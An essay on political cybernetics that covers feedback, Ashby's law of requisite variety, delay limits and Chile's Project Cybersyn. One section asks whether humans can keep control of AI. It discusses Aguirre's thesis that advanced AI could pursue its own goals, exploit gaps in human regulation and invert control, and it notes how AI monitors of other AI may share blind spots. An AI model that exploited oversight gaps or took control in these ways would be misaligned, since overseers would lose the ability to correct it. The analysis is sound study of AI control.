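# Societies as cybernetic steering systems and their capacity to control AI

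## What it means for a society to steer by feedback

Political cybernetics is a branch of political science that treats governments, and sometimes whole societies, as systems that steer by feedback. Such a system measures its surroundings, compares the results with a goal, acts on the difference and measures again to see what the action did. The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek *kybernetes*, steersman. Plato used the steersman as an image of the good ruler, and in the nineteenth century the French physicist André-Marie Ampère used the word as a name for the science of government. Modern cybernetics dates from the 1940s, when the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and a circle of engineers, physiologists and anthropologists looked for a single theory of self-regulation in machines and living things. Political scientists took it up in the 1960s. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since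 given it a new use, because people argue about whether humanity can keep control of AI systems, often without saying what that control would consist of.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat shows all the parts of a feedback loop, a circuit in which the results of one action help determine the next. A householder sets it to 20 °C. This setting is the reference value, the state the loop is meant to maintain. *Systems Theory in Design* (Dubberly Design Office, 2020) illustrates a thermostat in which a coil of two metals bends as the air cools and closes an electrical contact, turning on the heater. As the room warms, the coil bends back and opens the contact, turning the heater off. The temperature wavers around 20 °C as the heater cycles on and off.

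A disturbance is anything that pushes the steered variable away from its reference value, such as an open window or a cold night. The regulator, here the thermostat and the heater together, is the part of the system that counteracts disturbances. It doesn't have to detect the open window, because it responds to the resulting drop in temperature. Feedback can therefore cope with disturbances that no designer foresaw, as long as the heater is strong enough.

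A helmsman does the same with a compass, a course and a wheel. On large ships this feedback was incomplete. Hydraulic gear let a captain move a huge rudder with a miniature tiller, but the same swing of the tiller turned the ship by different amounts depending on its speed and how deep it lay in the water. According to *Heron's regulator, Drebbel's thermostat, and Watt's governor*, an engineer named Farcot solved this with a linkage that carried the rudder's actual position back to the tiller, so the helmsman could steer by where the rudder was instead of where he had meant to put it.

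How well a loop performs depends heavily on its gain, which is how strongly the regulator responds to a given deviation. In an example from American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control*, a speed controller set to 60 cannot hold that speed uphill, keeps adding up the shortfall, and may then send the car down the far side at 80. Delay, the time between a change and the correction that answers it, causes similar problems. Suppose a room has been four degrees too cold for some hours, and each hour a heating and cooling system changes the temperature by exactly enough to cancel the deviation on its gauge. With a current reading, the system corrects the room in one hour. With a reading one hour old, it adds the four degrees needed, then adds four more because the gauge still shows the room as too cold. By the fifth hour the room is four degrees too cold again, and the cycle repeats without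 end even though the equipment has no fault.

All these loops work by corrective feedback, which engineers call negative feedback. A deviation sets off an action that shrinks it. In amplifying, or positive, feedback, the action enlarges the deviation. *Cibernetica e ordine sociale* (Carradore 2013), a study of how cybernetics reached the social sciences, lists panics, inflation and arms races as examples. An amplifying loop runs until something breaks or the system settles into a new state.

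### Government as a communication network

Wiener worked on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In 1943 he, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published an essay that sorted behaviour by how it uses information about its target. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from the fly to correct the strike once it has begun. A cat chasing a mouse corrects its course as it runs, and heads for where the mouse is going to be. Politics has equivalents of both. A law that parliament passes and nobody revisits is like the frog's strike, because it isn't corrected in response to its effects.

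Wiener himself doubted that the method would carry over to society. As Carradore recounts, he argued at the end of *Cybernetics* (1948) that social scientists change the communities they study and have no cold, distant vantage point from which to watch them. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist born in Prague, took the step anyway. He had begun teaching in 1943 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener also worked, and the two became friends; Wiener later thanked him for his criticism in *God and Golem, Inc.*

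Deutsch's main theoretical work, *The Nerves of Government* (1963), focuses on the nerves of the body politic, the channels through which messages and decisions travel, rather than on its bones and muscles. He proposed that governing is more a matter of steering than of power, and that steering is a matter of communication. *Berechnendes Regieren* (Seibel, 2012) traces the circuit in Deutsch's block diagram. Receptors take in information about the surroundings. Filters sort it and pass part of it to a decision centre, which compares it with stored memories of earlier events and of the results of earlier actions. The decision centre forms preferences and sends out orders, and the results of those orders return to the receptors as new input.

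Governments mostly pursue moving targets, so Deutsch took his four measures from the pursuit of a moving target. Load is the amount and speed of change in the target's position. Lag, or delay, is the distance in space and time between the system's position and the target's. Gain is the size of the correction. Lead is the distance between the target's correctly predicted position and the position from which the latest signals came. For a health ministry that wants enough hospital beds in an epidemic, load is how fast patient numbers climb, and lag includes the days that pass before the count arrives and the beds open. Gain is the number of beds the ministry opens per thousand new cases, and lead is how far its forecast reaches beyond the last count. A heavy load or a long lag makes failure more likely, and a good forecast partly compensates for both. More gain helps only up to a point. Deutsch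 compared this to driving on an icy road, where the driver has to anticipate a skid early enough to stop it with small movements of the wheel, because a slow reaction or a hard turn makes the skid worse.

Deutsch applied the same reasoning to amplifying loops. Carradore describes a tactic of deliberate under-retaliation, found in a March 1962 statement by President Kennedy. Kennedy said that without an early agreement to ban nuclear tests, the United States would answer the earlier Soviet atmospheric tests with a smaller series of its own. If each reply is smaller than the provocation, the race slows. The partial test ban that Washington and Moscow signed in 1963 doesn't show that the tactic worked, because much else had happened in between, including the Cuban missile crisis.

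A government can learn that it chose the wrong goal, whereas a thermostat cannot learn that 20 °C was the wrong setting. Deutsch gave much attention to feedback that changes the goal as well as the action. He ranked purposes on four levels, which Apunen (1993), in *Semanttiset diagrammat ja Karl W. Deutschin yhteiskuntakybernetiikka*, lists in the original English: immediate satisfaction, self-preservation, preservation of the group, and "preservation of a process of purpose-seeking". A system on the top level protects its ability to go on choosing goals, even if it must give up a current goal. Carradore sees a danger in this, since a principle ranked above the group, such as the supposed value of a race, can also be used to justify crushing people.

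For Deutsch, to have power is to be able to make the environment or the other person give way, and so not have to learn. Power is therefore "neither the center nor the essence of politics", in a passage that Apunen quotes. It is a currency, useful for limiting damage where influence, habit or voluntary coordination has failed. The essence of politics is the "dependable coordination of human efforts and expectations" towards a society's goal. Deutsch thought that large concentrations of power could make a state less sensitive to its surroundings, and Seibel takes this to imply that the great empires of the past may have fallen because they had too much power rather than too little.

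### Channels in place of a will

In an older view, controlling a society means that one will prevails. Thomas Hobbes, whom Seibel contrasts with Deutsch, described in the seventeenth century a state in which the subjects authorise one sovereign, whose decisions then count as the decisions of all. Democratic talk of what "the people want" keeps this idea of control but puts the people's will in place of the sovereign's.

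In political cybernetics, control depends on which signals reach decision-makers, what is filtered out on the way, how long the signals take to arrive, and who has the means to act on them. Deutsch kept the term "political will" but used it more modestly, for a fairly settled pattern of preferences and inhibitions that a group has drawn from its past, consciously labels as its own, and uses to guide its actions. This pattern also narrows what the group later experiences, so a strong will can filter out evidence that the group's goal has become a bad one.

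If control depends on a society's channels of information, new leaders who inherit the old reporting lines will tend to repeat the old mistakes, and a country can steer itself better even if its people agree on no more than they did before. Deutsch suggested that one could write the history of revolutions as the history of governments badly informed about their own countries, with France in 1789 as his example. This is only a suggestion, since a government may know that bread is expensive and still lack the money or the allies to do anything about it.

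Seibel makes a deeper criticism, that Deutsch's theory does not tell a society which goals to pursue. West German authors elaborated the theory with enthusiasm in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but their designs mostly failed because society had never agreed on where happiness or prosperity lay or how to define them. The only demand that followed from the theory was to preserve and extend the system's capacity to learn, which Seibel thinks misses the point of a political ethic. He is right that a diagram of channels does not supply a reference value, but elections, bargaining and courts may supply one, and they are channels too. His criticism therefore weakens the thesis as an account of which goals a society has, but not as an account of how it reaches them.

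The main objection is that a system can be stable without anyone in it being in control. Diverse ecosystems stay stable because when one species declines, the others respond differently, and no species intends the result. Similarly, a dialect or a class barrier can persist for centuries without anyone who sustains it trying to do so. If any pattern that survives disturbances counts as steered, then the architecture of the channels "controls" everything that lasts, including things most people would be glad to get rid of, and the word "control" is no longer useful.

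### Setting goals and getting them

Much of the debate about losing control to AI never defines control. The preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) responds by defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. The definition excludes goals that would be met anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise by setting the goal that the sun will rise. The ecosystem does not have control under this definition either, because none of its species sets the goal.

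They separate the entity, which sets the goal, from the system through which it reaches the goal. A householder is an entity and the thermostat is part of a system. In politics the two overlap. The United States set itself the goal of landing a man on the moon, and reached it through a programme of up to 400,000 workers that included other parts of the same government and a good slice of the population. To be in control an entity needs four things:

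- It can set goals and set them again when they fail or stop being worth having.
- Its system has a working control loop, made up of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- Its system has requisite variety, that is, enough different responses to meet the disturbances that come, a condition that the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s.
- The goals of the parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery company does not steer its drivers' hands, but it does need them to want the parcels to arrive.

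Control in this sense comes in degrees, and a particular agent always exercises it at a particular level. A company can control its deliveries as a whole without controlling any one lorry.

Chin and colleagues want their definition to cover loose collectives, so they allow goals that nobody has ever stated. They say, for example, that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, which one can infer from what mathematicians do. They concede that attributing goals this way may be rather subjective, and this is the weakest part of their framework. If an observer may infer the goal from the behaviour, almost any durable collective will count as having reached its goal, and the dialect and the class barrier will qualify again. It is safer to count a goal only where there is evidence of it apart from the outcome, such as a statute, a published target, a vote, or people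 who complain and act when the variable drifts.

Humanity as a whole does badly by that stricter test. Chin and colleagues write that no one has authority over all of it, that it has no stated aims and that no one designed a control loop for it. In their account, its goals emerge from billions of people acting through culture, markets and institutions. They still think it can sometimes steer. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer. States agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. This response had every part of a feedback loop, including a written goal. But states built that loop to remove one family of chemicals, so it is little evidence of whether they could build another for a technology that many of them want.

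Some theorists reject the vocabulary altogether. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that an outsider can only perturb a social system, not command it, and they recommend working with the system's own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system, shaping its conditions and nudging it are very close to what they call control. They admit that much of the dispute is about emphasis. The one real disagreement is about whether nudges reliably produce the intended result, and only particular cases can decide that.

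### Where AI comes in

Governments want to keep the harm from AI systems below some level, and they need sensors, decisions and responses to do so, as they do for inflation or air pollution. AI can also overload feedback loops that have nothing to do with AI policy, and people then lose some control although no machine gains any. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence and research journals overwhelmed by fake submissions.

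AI is also becoming part of how societies steer. Police forces use facial recognition for sensing, sometimes with biased results. In 2025 it emerged that an American major general, William Taylor, had consulted ChatGPT on decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. Autonomous weapons have reportedly been used in Libya and Ukraine. Chin and colleagues see something new in this because earlier weapons increased what an army could do, whereas AI now influences what it decides to do. AI may also shift a society's goals. They cite a 2023 field experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after a return to the chronological feed. The experiment shows one way a society's goals could shift, though a single experiment on one platform cannot measure how far they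 do.

The two roles interfere with each other. A society that wants to correct its AI systems needs measurements and judgements that do not come from those systems, and it has fewer of these each time it hands a task over to AI.

Anyone can test a claim that a society steers something, including AI, by asking a few questions. For a thermostat, each question has a short answer.

- What does the loop hold steady? For the thermostat it is the temperature of the air around it. For a government it may differ from what the law names, as when an agency protects its budget.
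- Who sets the reference value, and can they change it? The householder can, with a finger. In a society the setter may be a parliament, a central bank, several bodies in dispute, or nobody whom one could name.
- What do the sensors pick up? A thermostat on a warm wall leaves the rest of the house cold, and official statistics have walls of their own.
- How late does the correction come, compared with how fast the disturbance moves? A few minutes are enough for a room. A law can take years.
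- How many different responses does the regulator have? A simple thermostat has two, on and off, and they suffice because a heated room can go wrong in so few ways.

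## What the theory proves about variety and delay

A feedback loop can fail because it has too few responses or because its responses come too late. Mathematicians and engineers have proved limits of both kinds, which apply to any regulator that meets the proofs' assumptions, whether a valve, a brain or a parliament. Some writers on AI infer from these limits that people must lose control of AI systems. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the proofs establish and assume.

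The limits on responses are stated in terms of variety, the number of distinguishable states or responses a system has. Engineers usually count variety in bits. One bit separates two possibilities, two bits separate four, and three bits separate eight.

### Ashby's game

Ashby presented his law of requisite variety in 1956 as a game between two players. D, for disturbance, chooses a row of a table. R, for regulator, sees the row and then chooses a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and R wants it to be *a*.

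| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R could force *b* or *c* just as reliably. But if R always plays α, D alone decides the outcome, which is *b* in row 1, *a* in row 2 and *c* in row 3.

Now suppose D has nine moves and R still has three. D sets the pointer on a round dial to any position from 0 to 8, and R can then turn it back zero, one or two steps. R can no longer bring the pointer to 0 every time. At best, R can bring it to 0 from positions 0, 1 and 2, to 3 from positions 3, 4 and 5, and to 6 from positions 6, 7 and 8, which leaves three possible outcomes.

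No strategy can leave fewer than three outcomes. Each response, such as "turn back one step", moves nine different positions to nine different positions. It can therefore bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome, and three responses can bring at most three. Nine disturbances then need at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 outcomes. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r/c* outcomes remain. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Here that is 3.17 − 1.58, or about 1.58 bits, the variety of three outcomes.

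The proof assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column of the table, meaning that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. If this condition fails, a regulator may need fewer responses.

Ashby's law of requisite variety is a mathematical result about tables of outcomes, and he pointed out that no experiment could overthrow it. Experiments can only show which table a regulator faces. The law gives a necessary condition for control, not a sufficient one. One of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and four responses, but none of its outcomes is *c*, so a player who wants *c* always loses. A finance ministry can likewise have many instruments, none of which produces the result it wants.

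Ashby also proved the law for disturbances that arrive without pause and with unequal probabilities. For this he used entropy, the measure of average uncertainty that the American engineer Claude Shannon had introduced. The result is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H_D(R)]

where H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the entropies of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses, and H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once one knows the disturbance. The bracket measures how far the responses depend on the disturbances, and only that part of their variety reduces the variety of outcomes. A welfare office that has fifty programmes and assigns them by lot has, for this purpose, no variety at all. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

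One of his exercises uses this to estimate how much disturbance a ship faces. From the bridge, the crew can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep the ship safe, so the gusts, shoals and traffic that threaten it must normally amount to no more than that. Because the estimate is based on a regulator known to succeed, it doesn't require a list of the dangers.

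### Buffering

Real systems absorb many disturbances without any response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, therefore gives the law with an extra term:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses, in bits. K is the variety that buffering removes before the regulator acts. If the dial has three notches and the pointer always slips into the nearest one, the nine disturbances lead to only three different results. K is then log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and three suitable responses can keep the outcome constant.

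Ashby used a tortoise and a fencer to illustrate the two ways of coping. The tortoise's shell reduces the effect of bites and blows to almost nothing, so the tortoise doesn't need to identify each attack. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. Societies use both methods. A country with full grain stores can ignore one bad harvest, while a country without them needs a rationing plan, import contracts and someone to read the crop reports.

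People often quote a stronger version of the law, that a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn reject it because it leaves out K. Their counterexample is a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving at random faster or slower. It copes with a complicated environment because these movements normally bring it to a better spot. This works only if a better spot is within reach and a bad spot doesn't kill the bacterium before it leaves.

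### What the good regulator theorem shows

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System*. The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system and so produces an outcome. They defined the best regulators as those that leave the least uncertainty about the outcome, and proved that the simplest of these always gives the same response to the same state. Its behaviour is then a mapping from the system's states to responses, which they called a model.

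In outline, the proof rules out two kinds of regulator. The first sometimes brings about outcome *a* and sometimes outcome *b* in the same state. It is not the best regulator, because outcomes would be more predictable if it always brought about whichever of the two was already more common overall. The second varies its responses in a state but always gets the same outcome. It is not the simplest, because it could drop all but one of those responses.

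Critics object that the title overstates the theorem. Even the three-entry rule by which R wins the first game counts as a model in the theorem's sense. If every state calls for the same response, the best and simplest regulator always does the same thing, and its "model" doesn't distinguish between states. The theorem does not show that the regulator contains a picture of the system that it could use to predict or plan. Conant and Ashby drew the corollary that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator. That is plausible, but it needs further assumptions, for example that the brain meets situations for which it has no stored answer.

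In *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, a critique of how management writers use cybernetics, Berrisford (2019) adds that a regulator models only the variables it tries to control. The theorem also covers only regulators that are both the best possible and the simplest, and no government is either. The theorem therefore does not show that a safety authority must understand every computation inside an AI model before regulating its use. The authority does need to respond differently to situations that call for different responses, and for some kinds of harm that may require considerable insight into the model.

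### Coordination costs fine-grained variety

Ashby's count treats the regulator as a single player, but a country has thousands of offices, and it matters which of them act together. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends Ashby's law to this case. It describes a system as a list of equal-sized components, each with a set of conditions it must respond to. The system matches its environment if every component responds differently to conditions that need different responses. The system's complexity at a given scale is roughly the information in behaviours that involve at least that many components.

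A system that matches its environment provably has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale. A surplus at one scale does not make up for a shortage at another. The measure of complexity used in the proof also obeys a sum rule, which means that a system's complexity added up over all scales depends only on what its individual components can do, not on how they are connected.

If eight officials each vote yes or no independently, they have eight bits of complexity at the scale of one official and none at any larger scale. If they vote in four fixed pairs, they have four bits at the scale of one official and four at the scale of two. If all eight always vote together, they have one bit at each scale from one to eight. The total across scales is eight bits in all three cases, so a system that coordinates more at large scales has less variety at small ones.

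Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate the trade-off with public policy. If towns have different educational needs, a school policy decided entirely in the capital will fail some of them. If each city sets its own policy on international trade, or its own rules for a company that spans the country, the result is just as poor, because the cities respond differently to a problem they share. AI produces both local and large-scale disturbances. A fault in a model that millions of people use appears everywhere at once and calls for one response, while the same model's effects on schools or hiring offices may differ from place to place.

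Comparing a system's complexity with its environment's can prove that the two do not match, but not that they do, because a system may have enough responses at every scale and still choose the wrong ones.

### How much information feedback needs

The disturbances in Ashby's game come from outside, but some deviations also grow by themselves, as an epidemic does. To keep up with them, the regulator needs a steady supply of new information, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the theorem's history from early versions by Wong and Brockett and by Baillieul to later ones that allow for noise.

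In the simplest case a deviation doubles each period, and the regulator needs at least one bit of feedback per period to keep it within bounds. If the regulator knows only that the deviation lies between −1 and 1, it knows only that the deviation will lie between −2 and 2 after doubling. With one bit, the regulator can learn whether the deviation is positive or negative. A positive deviation will lie between 0 and 2 after doubling, and a push of −1 puts it back between −1 and 1. A push of +1 does the same for a negative deviation. The regulator is then as uncertain as before, so one bit will be enough in the next period too. If the regulator gets only one bit every two periods, the range of possible deviations grows fourfold between messages and each message only halves it, so the range doubles every two periods whatever the regulator does.

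A deviation that quadruples each period needs two bits. When several deviations grow independently, their requirements add up. Deviations that shrink by themselves need no bits. The minimum is therefore the sum of log₂|λ| over all growth factors λ whose absolute value is greater than 1. This formula applies to linear systems, in which a deviation twice as large grows by twice as much. Kawan and Yüksel stress that nonlinear systems are harder, because a rule that holds near the target may fail far from it.

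Controlling one quantity that doubles every four months takes at least three bits of information a year, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. If a society fails to control such a quantity, the cause is therefore unlikely to be too little information about that quantity alone. But the society may have thousands of such quantities to watch, and the theorem assumes that each message arrives without delay.

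### What delay costs

Control engineers have a separate limit for messages that arrive late. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain it with a person who balances a stick on one hand. The stick starts to fall, the eye sees it, and the hand moves a fraction of a second later. The eye also makes small errors, and the hand responds to those too. Leong and Doyle ask how much larger the stick's swings can be than the errors that cause them, when the errors come in the worst possible rhythm. They prove that this worst-case amplification is at least

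e^(pτ)

where *p* is the rate at which the deviation grows by itself and τ (tau) is the total delay between measurement and action.

A short stick falls faster than a long one, so its *p* is larger. With a typical human delay of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a minimum amplification of 2.6 for a light stick with an effective length of one metre, and about 6.5 for one a quarter of that length. Anyone with a telescopic pointer can check that the short stick is harder to balance. Looking at a point low on the stick, which amounts to placing the sensor badly, raises the minimum further because some of the stick's movement is hard to see there.

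The limit does not depend on how the brain decides, so neither practice nor intelligence can overcome it. Only a shorter delay, a slower fall or a better view of the stick can overcome it. Leong and Doyle also describe a waterbed effect, in which a controller that suppresses errors at some frequencies must amplify them at others, much as pressing down one side of a waterbed raises the other.

For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, e^(pτ) is simply 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the delay. Some measures of AI capability do grow in this way. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put one doubling time at 4.2 months, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The measure was the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that leading AI systems complete in 80 per cent of attempts. With a doubling time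 of four months, the formula gives these minimum amplifications:

| Delay | Worst-case amplification is at least |
|---|---|
| One week | 1.04 |
| One month | 1.19 |
| Four months | 2 |
| One year | 8 |
| Two years | 64 |

Delay has little effect on a regulator that acts within a week. When a regulator needs a year, as many legislatures do, a measurement error of one unit leads to swings of at least eight units in the worst case.

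This is only an analogy. The deviation to be corrected would be something like the harm from AI systems, or the number of uses that no rule covers, rather than AI capability, which few governments are trying to hold at a fixed value. Either could grow faster or more slowly than capability. The formula also assumes a linear system and a regulator that never stops correcting. The exponent still applies, so delay has to be compared with the speed of the problem. A delay that was harmless when a problem doubled every five years can be ruinous when it doubles every four months.

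### People who steer with delays

In 1989 John Sterman, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an experiment on how people handle delays. He used the beer distribution game, a board game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player ships beer to fill orders from the next player down the chain and orders more from the next player up, except the factory, which brews its own. Beer arrives several weeks after it is ordered. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customer demand. The team tries to keep its total cost low, paying 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case owed to a customer.

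Customers ordered four cases a week for the first few weeks and eight a week from then on, but the players did not know this in advance. Stocks ran down along the chain, the players ordered heavily to refill them, and the beer kept arriving long after they had enough. Orders swung more widely at each step up the chain. On average, the teams' costs were about ten times Sterman's benchmark for good play.

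Sterman traced most of the excess to players watching their current stock and largely ignoring the beer they had ordered but not yet received. They therefore ordered the same missing cases again and again, much as the heating system with an hour-old gauge keeps adding heat it has already supplied. Many blamed the customers. When asked afterwards to sketch customer orders, most drew a curve that rose and fell, although the orders had changed only once.

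The e^(pτ) limit does not explain these costs, because a stock of beer does not grow by itself and a patient player could have avoided most of the swings. The game shows that people who could steer reasonably well despite a delay may still do much worse than the delay requires. A ministry would make a similar mistake if it tightened a rule a second time before the first tightening had any effect. But a ministry is very different from a four-person team with one product, and it has staff whose job is to keep track of measures already under way.

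### Must humans lose control of AI?

An AI system can need more guidance than people are able to give, even if it isn't hostile. Suppose a system reports truthfully, recognises every problem and asks a group of people whenever it is unsure what they want. The group can read, think and answer only so fast. If the system takes on more and more work, it will eventually have more questions than the group can answer, and it will have to act without an answer or wait.

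Ashby's law partly supports this reasoning. A regulator with fixed capacity can regulate only so much, however its members reorganise themselves. Ashby wrote that Hitler had only one man's capacity as a regulator, even though his control over Germany was said to be total. Chin and colleagues count time as well as strength, so a regulator may lack variety because it cannot react quickly enough or reach far enough.

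The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Control Inversion* (2025). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises his thesis as saying that people who set out to control an advanced AI system end up under its control. It also cites him as saying that people could not adequately understand or effectively intervene in a much more intelligent system, and that economic and geopolitical pressures drive developers to build such systems quickly.

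The law of requisite variety alone does not imply an inversion. In the game with the dial, a regulator with too few responses leaves three outcomes open, but D can control which of them occurs only if it picks its row with a goal in mind and not at random. An inversion therefore also requires that the AI system pursue goals of its own and exploit the gaps in human regulation. Some researchers expect this of advanced systems, but their reasons come from research on how AI systems acquire goals, not from cybernetics.

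Even the more modest conclusion, that people will be unable to keep up, depends on how many disturbances need a response. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam count two conditions as one if they call for the same response. Berrisford gives the example of a lake, which has few relevant states for an official who looks after its water level and many for a biologist who looks after its species. Similarly, most of what AI systems do in a day may make no difference to anything people want to protect. But someone has to separate the few decisions that matter from the rest. Doing this themselves uses up people's capacity, and if they leave it to the AI system, they depend on its judgement of what matters, which the favourable case assumed was sound.

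A society can also reduce variety at the source. In the formula, removing a bit from V(D) helps as much as adding one to V(R). An AI agent without access to a bank account cannot make a wrong payment, and requiring companies to test models before release can stop some faults before anyone has to respond to them. Ashby wrote that when a regulator's capacity is fixed, the main hope is to discover that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. Many disturbances repeat, for example, so one rule can cover thousands of similar cases. But a restricted agent is less useful, and a firm or country that restricts its systems may lose business to one that does not, which is the kind of pressure Aguirre describes.

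Regulators can use machines too. Ashby imagined twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They cannot do it by hand, but they may be able to if they become mechanics and look after air conditioners that do the regulating. In a smaller example, he considered a water bath whose temperature needs correcting a hundred times a day, which takes 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If the owner can specify a thermostat with a thousand bits, each of those bits settles about 36 decisions. The extra variety comes from the thermostat's contact with the water. On this model, a small number of people could oversee a great deal of AI activity through monitoring systems that they choose and maintain.

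This is the best answer to the argument from human limits, because it shows that slow thinkers do not have to make every decision themselves. Its weak point is maintenance. Twenty mechanics can tell with a thermometer whether an air conditioner works. People who use one AI system to monitor another need an equally independent way to check the monitor, and if both systems come from the same developer and the same training data, they may miss the same things. Barrett and colleagues, who apply a safety engineering method to AI, point out that a system with several layers of control can cause harm even when every component behaves as intended.

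Nobody has measured the quantities that would show whether society can control AI. Berrisford calls the variety of a large business incalculable, because its value depends on which of countless variables one chooses to count, and a society is larger. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but warn that neither has an agreed measure. They add that even a widening gap would not show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may still have a margin. Without such measures, the law of requisite variety implies neither that humans must lose control nor that they can keep it. The ship's bridge method would give an estimate only for a regulator that has already succeeded, and no regulator has yet faced AI systems much more capable than people.

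Delays are easier to measure than variety, because one can date when a harm began, when someone noticed it and when a correction took effect. The arguments about variety also do little to shorten delays. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that automatically halt trading within seconds. A government could put similar breakers on AI systems, but it would still have to decide when to lift a halt, who may override it and what to change before the systems run again. If a committee takes a year to make those decisions, the feedback loop that depends on them has a delay of a year, however quickly the breakers work.

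## Project Cybersyn and the viable system model, Chile 1971–1973

In the early 1970s the Chilean government received economic data about six months late, even as it was taking over much of the economy. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970 by a margin of 1.3 per cent of the vote, had brought the large mining companies and 68 other private firms into state ownership by the end of 1971. Workers had seized some factories, and fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year were on the government's original list. The government appointed managers known as interventors to run the firms. It divided these posts evenly among its coalition parties, whether or not each party had enough competent people.

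In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in the state development corporation, Corfo, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for advice. Beer, who had no degree, had risen through the steel industry, read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950 and applied its ideas to companies ever since. He arrived in Chile in November 1971 and made eleven visits of about two weeks each over the next two years. The system that he, Flores and a Chilean team designed became known as Project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". The historian Eden Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, reconstructed the project from interviews with its members and Beer's papers.

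### Five functions

Beer based the design on his viable system model, which describes the five functions any organisation needs to survive. He took the pattern from the human nervous system and numbered the functions from the bottom up. The model can be applied, for example, to a state-owned textile company with three plants.

1. Operations. The plants spin, weave and dye. Each deals with its own suppliers, machines and workforce, and runs itself as long as it does not endanger the company.
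2. Coordination. Plants that run themselves get in each other's way, for instance when two of them want the same lorry on the same morning. Timetables and a steady exchange of production figures prevent most of these clashes without anyone giving orders.
3. Day-to-day control. An operations manager divides money and materials among the plants and answers for the running of the company as a whole. This manager sees the plants mostly through figures that the plants supply, so the function includes audit, an occasional direct inspection that goes round the ordinary reports. Espejo (2015), in *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations*, shows audit separately from bargaining over resources in his version of the diagram. Raúl Espejo had directed the project in Chile.
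4. Outlook. Someone has to watch what is changing outside the company and plan for it. Most Chilean state companies had no such unit, and Beer thought that most companies elsewhere lacked one too.
5. Policy, or identity. The people at the top settle what the company is for, and they decide when those who run today's business disagree with those who plan tomorrow's. In a nationalised Chilean company this was the interventor's place.

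The pattern repeats at every scale, which Beer called recursion. Each plant has the same five functions, and the company as a whole is one operation within the textile sector. Herman Schwember, a team member, drew twelve nested levels, from the worker through the workshop, the company and Corfo up to the nation. Recursion had practical appeal because the team could use one design from the factory floor to the presidential palace.

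### Filters, amplifiers and alarms

A plant can be in thousands of states on any day, while a manager can attend to a few dozen matters. By the law of requisite variety, the manager has to reduce the variety that comes in or increase the variety that goes out, and Beer planned for both. Filters remove whatever needs no decision before it reaches the manager. A single order from the manager, such as one for more blankets, turns into hundreds of actions because the plants' own staff work out the details. If head office took away the plants' autonomy, it would have to work out all those actions itself.

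In Chile the filter was a set of computer programs called Cyberstride. Engineers visited the factories, drew flow diagrams of production and chose about five critical indicators for each, such as energy use or stocks of raw materials. One indicator was the share of the workforce absent that day, which Beer treated as a measure of "social unease". The programs compared each new figure with its normal range and with earlier figures. They used Bayesian statistics to estimate whether an unusual figure marked the start of a trend, a jump to a new level or a temporary deviation. If a hundred plants each sent five figures a day and one figure in fifty was out of range, the people at the centre would have ten figures to look at instead of five hundred.

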